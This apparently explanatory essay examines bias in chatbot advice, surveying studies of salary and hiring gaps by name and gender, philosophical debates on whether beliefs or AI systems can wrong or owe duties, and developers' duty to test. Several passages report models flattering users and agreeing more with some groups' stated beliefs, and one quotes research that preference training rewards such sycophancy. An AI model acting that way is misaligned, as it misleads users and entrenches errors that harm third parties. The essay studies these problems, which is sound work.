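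Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a user profile, 80.1% with a privileged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6% in the same conditions. Adding any profile lowered Claude's score far more than changing the user from privileged to disadvantaged did, so irrelevant detail may be as much of a problem as prejudice. Some small models scored higher for disadvantaged users, Qwen2.5 7B by almost seven points.

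The clearest progress in these studies is on names and in GPT-5.2's responses that leave a user's race unknown. There is no comparable evidence of progress on dialect, stated identity or stored profiles. The newest model studied is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the size of these gaps in current products is uncertain.

### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

Most of these gaps are errors, which makes them easy to condemn. A harder case is a guess that fits the statistics. In 1995, on the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at his club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Philosophers who discuss the case suppose that most of the black men in the club were staff, so that her guess was a good bet. Some of them hold that she wronged Franklin as soon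 as she made the guess, before she opened her mouth. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief about a person can wrong that person, apart from anything the believer does.
2. When a belief might wrong someone, it takes more evidence to justify it.
3. Statistics about a group do not supply the extra evidence, because they leave open the possibility that this person is an exception.
4. So a belief about an individual that rests only on group statistics is unjustified and can wrong the person, however accurate the statistics are.

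Basu and Schroeder defend the first premise in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019). In their main example, a woman with a drinking problem has been sober for months and stays sober at a party, where a colleague spills wine on her sleeve. Her spouse smells it and concludes that she has relapsed. The spouse has some evidence and has not yet said or done anything, but the woman has reason to feel hurt by the belief itself.

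One worry is that people cannot choose their beliefs. Another is that morality would tell people to believe against their evidence. Basu and Schroeder answer both with the second premise, that the moral stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief needs. If this is right, the spouse never has to choose between being fair and being rational, because the smell of wine was not enough evidence.

Schroeder and Basu give different accounts of which beliefs wrong people. Schroeder argues in *When Beliefs Wrong* (2018) that only beliefs that falsely diminish someone can wrong them. Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a waiter who expects a poor tip because of a customer's race wrongs the customer even if the prediction turns out to be right.

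Much of the case for the third premise comes from Moss's *Probabilistic Knowledge* and *Moral Encroachment* (both 2018). Moss argues that when people form opinions about someone, they often have a moral duty to keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the generalisation. As long as that possibility remains open, they do not know that the generalisation applies. Moss extends this to opinions about probability, so the woman at the club could not excuse herself by saying she had only thought that Franklin was *probably* an attendant.

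In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Gardiner rejects the second premise and holds that evidence alone determines whether a belief is justified. Her example is a visitor to a firm who assumes that a woman there is an administrative assistant because most of the women there are. The evidence about most of the women does not justify the visitor's belief about this one, and we can see the mistake without a moral premise. Franklin's case fits this diagnosis well. By his account, all the club's attendants wore uniforms and he did not, so the woman let a weak generalisation override better, visible evidence. The chatbot made the same mistake with Maria, who had stated her degree and experience.

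The two sides mainly disagree about cases where nobody has overlooked anything and the group statistic is the only evidence. Gardiner can accept "she is probably an assistant" as justified and look for any moral fault in the wider understanding behind it, such as an assumption that women belong in those jobs, while Moss can still find the opinion itself unjustified. An advantage of Gardiner's view is that two people with the same evidence are entitled to the same opinion. Moss's view better explains why a person might resent even a careful estimate.

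Gendler argues in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) that in a society structured by race, even people who reject its racial categories are affected. They can fail to take in relevant base rates, and so lack true information, or they can know the base rates and spend effort suppressing the resulting associations. In medicine, ignoring base rates can be dangerous. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness with nausea may not be an emergency for most men but is a sign of a heart attack in many women. A chatbot that refused to consider a patient's sex could miss it. Moss's position allows the chatbot to consider sex, because it can raise the possibility of a heart attack without concluding anything about the woman. A guess that she is exaggerating would be harder to defend.

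### A system that may have no beliefs

The argument starts from beliefs, and a language model may have none. Moss's version is the easiest to adapt because it covers probabilities, which a model does compute. But those are probabilities about which word comes next, and a high probability for "flexible" after Maria's name is not obviously an opinion about her. Internal activity that tracks a user's gender is closer to an opinion, but it is still not a judgement that Maria wants a smaller job.

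A machine's unspoken judgement may also not matter to people as a spouse's does. The partner in Basu and Schroeder's example is hurt because her spouse's opinion of her is part of the marriage. Few people have such a stake in a chatbot's opinion, although some users of companion chatbots might.

Maria got worse advice than Greg on the same facts because of her name, which is unjustified unequal treatment whether or not a belief caused it. The OLMo-2 result suggests that this can happen even without an inference. Acting on a group-based guess is therefore enough to make the treatment unfair, and "acting" should include saving the guess to memory or passing it to an advertiser, since other decisions about her may then rely on it. If the guess never affects anything, the case that it wrongs her is much weaker and depends on whether the system has something close enough to beliefs.

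### Tact needs inference

A ban on inference would still damage harmony between people, which is a value in the bias rule's own tradition. Harmony depends on tact, which means noticing how others feel and adjusting to it. Johann Friedrich Herbart, a German philosopher of education, thought that teachers needed tact to judge when a pupil was ready for a new idea. In a well-known story, Queen Victoria saw a dinner guest drink from his finger bowl and drank from her own to spare him embarrassment. She had to infer how he would feel once he noticed his mistake.

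A considerate chatbot has to make similar inferences, and these can rest on stereotypes. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, giving most models more information about the user made them worse at reading emotions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots and GPT-4.1, found in exploratory comparisons that GPT-4.1 showed vulnerable users more warmth and probed them less, and that it agreed with women's stated beliefs more often than with men's. Agreement feels considerate, but it makes a mistaken woman less likely than a mistaken man to be corrected.

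A system can avoid part of the conflict by inferring a person's present state from what they have just written and ignoring what group they belong to. Someone who writes "I have read this three times" is probably frustrated, whatever their name is. Tact also involves restraint, so tactful people often ignore what they could notice and do not ask strangers personal questions.

### Three policies

Suppose Irena writes in halting English that her husband died last month and asks how to claim his pension. A chatbot might guess that she is grieving, needs simple wording, has little schooling and is an immigrant.

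The first policy is to infer nothing about the person. Irena would get the same answer as a lawyer who asked the same question, including the deadline and the right to appeal. This protects her from the treatment that Poole-Dayan and colleagues observed, but the answer might be in official language she cannot follow and might not mention her loss. The policy is also hard to carry out. The method in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation* removes identity details that are irrelevant to the question before the model answers, which reduces the bias considerably. However, it works on details that people state, and Irena's level of English shows in every sentence she writes. Her question also has to mention her marriage, because the pension depends on it.

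The second policy is to infer but not act. The chatbot could guess that Irena has little schooling and still tell her about the appeal. It could use the guess about grief and disregard the others, much as a tactful official does. But neither Irena nor anyone else in the conversation can check whether a guess affected the answer, and there is some evidence that it would. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for salary advice, the race it inferred was associated with a difference of about $1,240 in the recommendation, compared with about $240 for the race the researchers signalled. On Basu's view, a guess that Irena is uneducated might also wrong her even if it changed nothing, provided that the system has beliefs.

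The third policy is to ask. The answer depends on whether the pension was private or from the state, and in which country, and Irena knows both. Asking her replaces a guess with a fact and lets her decide what to disclose. But a list of questions is a burden for someone in mourning, and a question can itself rest on a stereotype, as it would if the chatbot asked about immigration status only when a person's English was poor.

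Asking is the best of the three when the answer depends on a fact the person can supply, as long as the chatbot would ask anyone else the same question. Most other parts of the answer don't require asking. The chatbot can offer condolences because Irena said her husband had died. It can use short sentences and ordinary words for everyone, and offer a translation, without guessing how much schooling she has had. It should always include the appeal deadline, because she could lose the pension if it is left out, and no guess about her would justify that risk.

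## Whether an AI system can owe a duty

The claim that Irena's chatbot should mention the appeal deadline can mean that the chatbot owes her this, or that somebody should have built it to do so. While the chatbot works well, the distinction makes no practical difference. It matters when the chatbot gives someone bad advice and she wants to know whether the chatbot or the people responsible for building it failed her.

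Suppose Maria and Greg, who are again equally qualified, each receive an offer for the same finance manager job and ask the chatbot on a careers website what to request. It tells Greg to ask for $126,000 and negotiate for company shares, but tells Maria to ask for $120,000 and bring up remote work. She asks for $120,000 and gets it.

Recent models give men and women different negotiation advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four models 80,000 requests about equally qualified candidates, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets for men, with an average gap of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When ranking 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate, the models tended to place remote work and parental leave higher for women, and share options and relocation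 help higher for men. These differences closely matched how 500 American adults sorted the same terms between caregivers and breadwinners.

These gaps are larger than the earlier findings on names would suggest. The pronouns may account for some of the difference, since they indicate gender more clearly than names do. Even so, a gap of almost $16,000 means that the progress on names does not extend to every model and task.

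Maria cannot spot the problem, because a salary request has no single correct figure. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), GPT-4o's recommendations differed by about $23,000 depending on whether the prompt was in the employee's voice or the employer's. With a difference that large, $120,000 looks reasonable.

### The argument that only people owe the duty

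Many philosophers would say that the chatbot cannot have failed Maria, because it owed her nothing:

1. Only a moral agent can owe a duty.
2. A moral agent must be able to grasp reasons and to answer for what it does.
3. AI systems do not grasp reasons, or cannot answer for what they do.
4. So the duty to keep bias out of Maria's advice belongs to people.

Deborah Johnson defends a version of this argument in *Computer systems* (2006). She takes five conditions from the philosophy of action that behaviour must meet before we can judge it morally as an action. Computers can meet four of them: an outward event occurs, an internal state causes it, it has an effect, and the effect can help or harm someone. The chatbot's reply to Maria meets all four. The remaining condition requires mental states, including an "intending to act", and Johnson thinks computers lack these.

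Johnson gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her, while Jack, who also has a gun at hand, does nothing. Only John formed the intention, and Johnson traces this to his freedom. She says some programs may be non-deterministic, but she does not accept that they are free in the same way, because we have no way of knowing whether their non-determinism resembles human freedom. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents, which would require knowing that the two are different.

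Johnson still gives machines a place in morality. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, its designers and the soldiers who laid it did not intend that death, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and what it did. Designer, artifact and user acted together. In the salary case, the developer is the designer, and the users are the website that deployed the model and Maria, who typed the question. Maria helped cause her own loss but could not have foreseen it, so having a part in an action cannot be enough for blame.

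### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject the second premise. They separate moral agency from responsibility and propose a "mind-less morality" in which an agent need only be able to respond to a stimulus, change its state without one, and change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something has these abilities depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. The observer then sets a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

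A chatbot that only waits for messages and never learns from them would fail two of the three tests, while one that keeps a memory and starts tasks on its own would arguably pass. The level of abstraction matters even more in Maria's case. The figure looks sensible to an observer who sees only her conversation, but one who compares thousands of conversations could set a limit on the average gap between women and men and find that the chatbot exceeds it. No single reply would then be the violation, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on judging an agent's individual actions.

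This approach lets people call the chatbot's conduct bad without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind or could have noticed the bias. But Maria wants more than a judgment that the conduct was bad. A duty is owed to someone, who can demand an explanation or a remedy from whoever breaks it. Floridi and Sanders set responsibility aside, so on their account an agent can do evil to Maria without owing her anything.

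Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, also holds that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person, but he sets stricter conditions. One is that people can explain the robot's behaviour only by ascribing to it some "intention" to do good or harm. The salary chatbot probably fails this condition, since biased training data could explain the gap without any intention.

### Understanding and answerability

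One of the third premise's two claims, that AI systems do not grasp reasons, has weakened since Johnson wrote. A current language model can explain a rule against bias and apply it to a new example. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law could understand many mental states by their function. An intention, for instance, arguably consists largely of a disposition to pursue an end and avoid whatever would frustrate it. Developers already try to train such dispositions into their models. Courts cannot observe human intentions directly either, so they infer them from outward evidence. They might treat a system as "knowing" whatever someone has typed into it, and use its written reasoning as evidence of what it was trying to do.

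On this view, the chatbot knew Maria's qualifications because she had supplied them. It would be harder to show that the chatbot knew it was treating her worse than Greg, because it could not see his conversation.

The claim that AI systems cannot answer for what they do has held up better. A chatbot can produce an apology, but it has no money to compensate Maria and may have no record of her a week later. Punishing it would be pointless unless it has interests that punishment could harm. The argument therefore succeeds for today's systems, mainly because of this claim. It would be weaker against a system that persisted over time, held resources and had such interests.

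### When no person seems responsible either

If the machine cannot be responsible, the blame should fall on people, but they may not deserve it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can no longer predict or control what they will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Robert Sparrow raised a similar worry in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it would be hard to justify blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for it.

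Johnson thinks an AI system cannot owe a duty. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks her conclusion still holds, because people who release something they cannot predict are taking a risk and should take care over it. Her argument is convincing when the makers were careless, but less so when they took every reasonable precaution and the harm still surprised them.

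By 2026, a company launching a career adviser had good reason to test it for a salary gap, because *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) had already found that models suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men.

Dividing the blame remains difficult because Born and colleagues cannot tell which stage of a model's training or use produces the gap, and different parties control different stages. But Maria has grounds for complaint without knowing the exact shares, since the developer and the website could each have checked the advice and each can be held responsible for not doing so.

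### Reading "the AI should" as a design requirement

On the design reading, Zeng, Lu and Sun's rule works like a building regulation that a lift should not close its doors on a passenger. Such a regulation would set a standard for manufacturers to meet and inspectors to check, without implying that the lift has obligations.

On this reading, the developer failed Maria by supplying a system that did not meet the requirement, and the website failed her if it used the system without testing it. Both companies must put things right. If the model could have detected the bias, the developer also failed by not getting it to do so.

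The comparison with a lift is imperfect. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, points out that trained models are not code in the ordinary sense and do not follow fixed rules. A developer cannot add a line of code that prevents lower figures for women in every possible conversation. Developers train the model on general principles and hope it applies them to new cases. The design requirement then includes an instruction that the model has to interpret, which is one reason such rules easily sound like duties.

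Two documents from 2017 seem to disagree on whether an AI system can owe a duty. Under Article 9 of *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), AI should follow the same policies as the society's members. Members should always be fair (Article 4), and they should verify the effects of the technology they have developed and warn society of any danger (Article 7). A chatbot that followed both articles would have to treat Maria fairly, check its own advice and report the gap.

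JSAI did not expect this to happen soon. Its ethics committee explained that Article 9 extends the guidelines to the artifacts members make, much like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics (JSAI, 2017). The committee wanted to start a discussion about what it would mean for AI to comply, and thought a public raised on the robot cartoons *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* could easily imagine AI as a member of society. Since compliance is a condition of *becoming* a member, a biased chatbot would fail to qualify rather than break a duty it already had.

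According to the IEEE text quoted by Zeng and colleagues, AI should remain subordinate to human judgement and should not receive "rights and privileges equal to human rights" for the foreseeable future. A society could accept both this passage and the Japanese article, although they seem to conflict, because the article is about AI's duties and the IEEE passage is about AI's rights and who has the final say.

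### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose roughly that combination for the law. They would make AI agents "legal actors", meaning that the law would attribute actions to them and impose duties on them without necessarily giving them rights. Legal persons have both rights and duties, but one can exist without the other. The law protects young children and people in comas while expecting little or nothing of them in return. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity could also have duties without rights, provided that it can reason about its duties and change its behaviour accordingly. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

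This challenges the first premise only for legal duties. A legislature can impose a legal duty on anything that can respond to it, as long as the result is useful. But the chatbot does not necessarily wrong Maria morally when it breaks a legal duty.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has an ugly precedent in slavery, which imposed legal duties on people who had no rights. They reject slavery as a model for anything, and they leave open whether some AI systems might deserve protection. They also doubt that a society could indefinitely withhold rights from systems that had become important to its economy and law. They are mainly concerned with high-stakes uses such as government, and with agents as capable as human experts, so applying the idea to salary advice stretches it.

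A simpler approach would treat an AI system as breaking the law whenever a human who did the same thing would break it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, considers this a useful fiction with limits. AI agents may soon deal with hundreds of people at once, delegate work to copies of themselves and erase their own memories, and a court would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. He also points out that an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one. A court could hold the careers website liable on the same principle only if the chatbot itself had a duty it could break. This is an advantage of giving AI systems actual duties, but lawmakers could get the same result by making the website directly liable for biased advice.

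If the chatbot were a legal actor, it would have failed Maria, at least if it could recognise the bias. The companies would have failed her too, because O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and those who direct AI agents to ensure the agents comply. Since an actor without rights owns nothing, any compensation would have to come from people or companies.

Critics of legal personhood for machines fear that it would let companies escape responsibility in this situation. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address of 30 October, Pope Leo XIV described machines as tools and warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. The English text reproduced in Marcus's *Report from the Vatican* (2026) describes the danger as "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". The warning does not strictly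 apply to duties without rights, but a company can blame a machine whatever the machine's legal status. The website's operator could tell Maria that the chatbot made a mistake and do nothing more.

Older kinds of non-human legal person avoided this problem because people acted for them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without such a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a technical safeguard, a register that would refuse any agent whose ownership was unclear. An agent that became detached from its owner would lose its authority once its credentials expired. Under such a rule, giving the chatbot a duty would add to human responsibility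 without replacing it.

### Who is to blame and who should act

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing who is to blame with who should act. Blame depends on what someone knew and could control in the past, while who should act next depends on who has the information and the means. A pharmacist who notices that a doctor has prescribed ten times the safe dose did not cause the error, but is the last person who can stop it. Pharmacists are moral agents, so they can owe the patient that check. A smoke alarm is also well placed to prevent harm, and people can install one without deciding whether it owes them anything.

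The chatbot can still change the reply before Maria reads it. It could base the figure on the job, the city and her experience, and list the same negotiable terms for everyone. If testing shows that it can notice when her name has affected the figure, there is a strong case for making it check, even if it can never deserve blame. This ability would not excuse the developer, because a company that could have had its model catch the error but did not has a weaker excuse than one whose model could not have caught it.

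The developer and the website are better placed to find the pattern, because they can send the chatbot thousands of paired requests, as Born and colleagues did, and compare the answers. They are also the only ones who can do much for Maria now that she has accepted $120,000. The developer can retrain the model, and the website can look up who asked for salary advice and tell them that the figures were skewed. Maria could use that message to reopen the negotiation, and it will help her more the sooner it arrives, so the website should not wait for the two companies to agree on who was at fault.

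## From refraining to looking: how far the duty reaches

Suppose the developer of Maria's salary adviser had trained the model not to stereotype and told it to base every figure on the job and the candidate's experience, but had never compared the figures that women and men received. The staff could say in good faith that their chatbot does not discriminate, even though it would still suggest $120,000 to Maria and $126,000 to Greg.

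The staff understand the negative duty as not putting bias into the product. By that standard they have met it, but they have failed the positive duty because they never looked for bias. A critic could hold them to a stricter negative duty, under which any unfair figure is a breach whatever the company intended, but in practice meeting that duty also requires looking. A driver reversing out of a parking space must not hit anyone, so she has to check behind the car, and a company likewise has to check its product to reliably keep bias out.

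A company can test thoroughly and still miss the gap. It would then have met the positive duty, but Maria would still have lost money, and the company should put that right.

The driver checks behind her own car because she must not cause harm. If she sees another driver about to hit someone, she has good reason to shout, but that is a duty to help, which most people consider weaker and more dependent on how much helping demands. An AI system checking its own output for bias differs in a similar way from one correcting its users' prejudices.

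### The case for a positive duty

The argument that developers and their systems should look for generated bias has four premises:

1. Generated bias harms people.
2. It usually stays hidden unless someone looks for it.
3. The system and its makers are better placed than the user to find it.
4. Looking costs little relative to the harm.
5. So the system and its makers should look for it, and correct what they find.

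The conclusion also depends on the moral principle that whoever causes a harm should look for it when looking takes little effort and nobody else is likely to find it. Few people would reject that principle in the driver's case. People are more likely to doubt that the premises are true of chatbots.

### Does biased advice do harm?

Because a chatbot only advises, Maria can ignore its figure and a manager can ignore its view of a job applicant. One might therefore expect people to filter out the bias before it hurts anyone. Official guidance on AI in hiring often relies on this expectation by requiring a person to review the system's recommendations.

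Two sets of experiments suggest that people are bad at filtering out AI bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States played recruiter for 16 occupations. They had four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates. Two of the qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so choosing three qualified candidates meant choosing more from one group than the other. The AI was a simulation that recommended candidates at rates the researchers set.

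For well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time when they had no AI recommendations. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. The team also tested a milder bias, which matched how three real language models had ranked such résumés. In that test, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time.

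The study used paid online participants with nothing at stake, and a professional recruiter might resist the recommendations more. All the candidates were men, and ChatGPT had written their work histories. The team also discarded 429 rounds because early participants had seen some recommendations at the wrong rates. Even so, the shifts are too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

People might still lose the bias once the recommendations stop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether the bias becomes part of a person's own judgement. Fifty people glanced at groups of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers labelled the groups "sad"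 65% of the time.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the training data don't show which answer is right, a program can improve its score by guessing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". It then answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight bias toward "sad", it did not exaggerate the bias.

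Another 50 people then did the task alongside the biased program, giving their own answer to each group of faces before they saw the program's. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50% beforehand to 61% in the last block of trials. Because they answered first, they could not have been copying the program, so they must have learned its bias. People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's did not change in this way.

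Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement. They asked people which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, then showed them pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. Participants saw each set of pictures for only a second and a half, but the share of their choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%.

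Nobody knows how long these effects last, because the researchers measured them immediately. A six-point shift might fade by the next morning or grow with daily use. The experiments also give a reason to correct bias beyond protecting its immediate victims. When people judged the direction of moving dots alongside an *accurate* program, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

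### Would users notice?

Some bias is obvious without a statistical test, such as Claude's condescension in telling a user that a question lay outside the experiences of a small village. Users complain about such replies and journalists publish them, so a company might reasonably wait for reports.

But complaints are a skewed sample of what goes wrong. People can recognise an insult from a single answer, so they complain about insults but not about low salary figures. In the experiment with dots, 120 people worked with an accurate program, a biased one and an erratic one. The biased program distorted their judgement as much as the accurate one improved it, yet they reported that the biased one had influenced them less.

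Noticing the problem also offers little protection. In the hiring study, people who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants followed the most extreme recommendations about 90% of the time. Some of them apparently recognised the bias, but this did little to stop them from following it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and reduce AI bias in their decisions.

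### Who is best placed to look?

Users know things about themselves that no developer does, so asking them is usually the best way to clear up a misunderstanding about one person. Developers are better placed to compare how a model treats different people, because they can automate the test. Maria could pose as Greg and ask again, but she would first have to suspect something, and then repeat the exercise dozens of times to rule out chance. The model falls between Maria and the developer, since it sees only her conversation but could draft an answer to the same question under another name. Whether it would judge the two drafts fairly needs to be tested, and the bias that skewed its first answer might also skew its check.

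Outside researchers are a serious alternative to the developer for detecting bias. Born and colleagues found the salary gaps without any help from the companies, and they had no product to defend. But outsiders can't see the operator's hidden instructions or the notes a system has saved about a user, and they can't retrain the model to correct what they find. Their work makes the developer's own search easier by showing where to start.

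### What looking costs

If each request cost two cents, a test as large as Born and colleagues', with 80,000 requests, would cost $1,600. If skewed advice cost ten women $200 each, they would lose $2,000, more than the price of the test. But the company pays for the test and the women bear the losses, so self-interest alone may not lead the company to run it.

The harder objection is that the search for bias has no end. Twenty traits, fifty kinds of request and ten languages make 10,000 combinations. Testing each with 1,000 requests takes ten million requests and, at the same price, costs $200,000. A large developer can afford that, and Tonneau and colleagues sent more requests in a single study. But people have several traits at once. There are 1,140 ways to choose three traits out of twenty, and testing them all across the same requests and languages would cost $11.4 million for each new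 model. Checking live answers costs even more, because drafting every reply a second time under another name roughly doubles the computing.

Looking for bias can also intrude on people. To learn whether its users get equal treatment, a company has to know or guess their sex, race and religion, and this kind of guessing is what led to bias in the first place. Tests with invented pairs of users, such as Greg and Maria, avoid this but are less realistic than actual conversations.

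These objections limit the duty but don't defeat it. A developer can start with the tasks where a skewed answer could harm someone's finances, health or legal rights, and with the groups for which earlier research has found a gap. In those cases, the effort of looking is small compared with the harm. The case for searching for every conceivable bias in every conversation is much weaker.

### Fault for a bias that nobody noticed

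Maria's developer might accept all this and still plead ignorance. Philosophers have debated this excuse about implicit bias, which is the automatic association of a group with a bad trait. Such associations can affect a person's judgement without their awareness. For example, a lecturer who sincerely believes in equality may still give an essay a lower mark because of the name on it.

Jennifer Saul argued in 2013 that we should not blame people for an implicit bias that they are completely unaware of and that comes solely from living in a sexist culture. Even when they learn of it, they cannot control it immediately. But in *Ranking Exercises in Philosophy*, Saul says that people may well deserve blame if they know enough about their biases and how to correct for them but do nothing.

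Kelly and Roedder tentatively suggested in 2008 that an implicitly racist attitude could be wrong even if the person who has it is not to blame for having it. They also described a "savvy grader" who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* explains, ought to know the research on bias and adjust marks accordingly.

Holroyd, in *Responsibility for Implicit Bias* (2012), goes further and argues that people can sometimes deserve blame for letting a bias influence them, even if they did not notice. Willpower works badly against bias, and people who suppress a stereotype often show it more strongly once they stop trying. But just as pianists learn to play well through practice rather than willpower, people can gain long-range control over bias, for instance by removing names from essays before marking them. Lack of awareness can't always be an excuse either, because we are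 unaware of much that influences us, and excusing every unnoticed influence would excuse almost everything we do.

Washington and Kelly, in *Who's Responsible for This?* (2016), ask what a person should have known. They imagine two people on hiring committees who believe in equality but have implicit biases they don't know about, and who favour applicants with white-sounding names. One is hiring in 1980, before the research on implicit bias existed. The other is hiring in 2014 and has vaguely heard of the research but never looked into it. Washington and Kelly blame the second much more, as they would blame a doctor who loses a patient because she hasn't kept up with new treatments. They compare implicit bias to blood pressure, which people can't feel but can have measured. The responsibility to check falls first on people in certain roles, such as those who hire, teach or decide who gets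 help.

Holroyd (2015), in *Implicit bias, awareness and imperfect cognitions*, rejects their view that knowledge available in a person's surroundings can settle the matter. Holroyd asks what the individual could and should have known, and whether failing to know it was a fault. This difference matters little for a large developer, whose own staff read and write the research, but more for a careers website with three employees who bought the model in good faith and have never heard of a salary gap.

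A developer has less excuse than the committee member in one respect. A recruiter who has read a résumé as Greg's can't read it again as Maria's with fresh eyes, but a developer can restart the model and give it the same résumé under the other name. The chatbot's training text may well include the studies on salary bias, so it may have more information about that bias than the committee member had in 2014, but it can't test itself between conversations unless someone arranges it. "We did not know" is a poor defence if the developer could have arranged the test and had reason to expect a gap, but a much better one for a bias that nobody had any reason to suspect.

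### When the user brings the bias

Daniel runs a garden centre. He pastes five job applications into a chatbot, asks for a shortlist of three, and adds that he doesn't want anyone over fifty because they can't learn the till software. The two strongest applicants are 54 and 58.

The negative duty rules out two replies the chatbot could give. The first is to agree with Daniel that older staff tend to struggle. Researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Daniel supplied the prejudice, but the chatbot would be asserting it, so it would count as generated bias. The second is to leave the two applicants off the list without endorsing his remark. The chatbot would then be treating them worse because of their age, and it makes no difference to them whose idea that was.

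If the chatbot says nothing about the remark and shortlists the best three, it treats the applicants fairly but misleads Daniel, who will assume it followed his instruction. The honest course is to tell him it did not use age. Saying so already comes close to challenging his instruction, and the chatbot could go on to explain that a person's age says little about whether they can learn to use a till, and that rejecting them for it may be illegal.

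There is a respectable case against going that far. Daniel asked for a shortlist, not moral instruction, and adults are entitled to their opinions. A company whose product talks to hundreds of millions of people would have enormous power if it set out to improve their views. People also defer to machines for poor reasons. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants who saw another person disagree with them changed their answer 11% of the time. When the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's, participants changed theirs 32% of the time. So a chatbot would influence Daniel partly because he thinks machines know better, regardless of how good its argument was.

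The same deference makes it dangerous for a model to agree too readily. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They found sycophancy in a wide range of leading models. It can make users less willing to take responsibility and to repair a quarrel, but it can also make them trust and prefer the model more. A developer that trains its model on users' preferences may therefore be rewarding it for agreeing with Daniel. The summary does not mention prejudice, but Daniel seems unlikely to reconsider his view of older workers if the model tells him he is right.

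Challenging people's beliefs can change them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Prejudice may be harder to change, since it often rests on dislike as well as false beliefs. Washington and Kelly cite experiments in which confronting people who expressed a bias reduced their prejudiced behaviour, but they were confronted by other people, not by an AI. The conspiracy study also supports the worry about power, because a system that can talk people out of a false belief might be able to talk them into one.

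The deciding fact in Daniel's case is that his mistake will harm other people. His autonomy covers his opinion of older workers but not their chance of a job, and they are not in the conversation to speak for themselves. The chatbot should point out the mistake once, briefly and with reasons he can check, and then help him with a fair shortlist. If he wants to argue, the chatbot can argue back. If he had grumbled about young people while asking for a soup recipe, it could have just given him the recipe. Contested political opinions need separate treatment, because a chatbot that corrected them would be taking sides.

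People can also be prejudiced about themselves. Suppose Maria writes that women shouldn't push on salary, so she will ask for $110,000. She is the only one who stands to lose, which makes it more paternalistic to press her. But she can't choose freely if she doesn't know what she is giving up. The chatbot should tell her the figure it would give anyone with her experience, then help her ask for whatever amount she chooses, since she may have information about her employer that the chatbot lacks.

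### Five versions of the duty

The demand that an AI system avoid and correct bias can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. The system avoids biases that its makers already know about. Maria's developer meets this version, and she is still $6,000 short.
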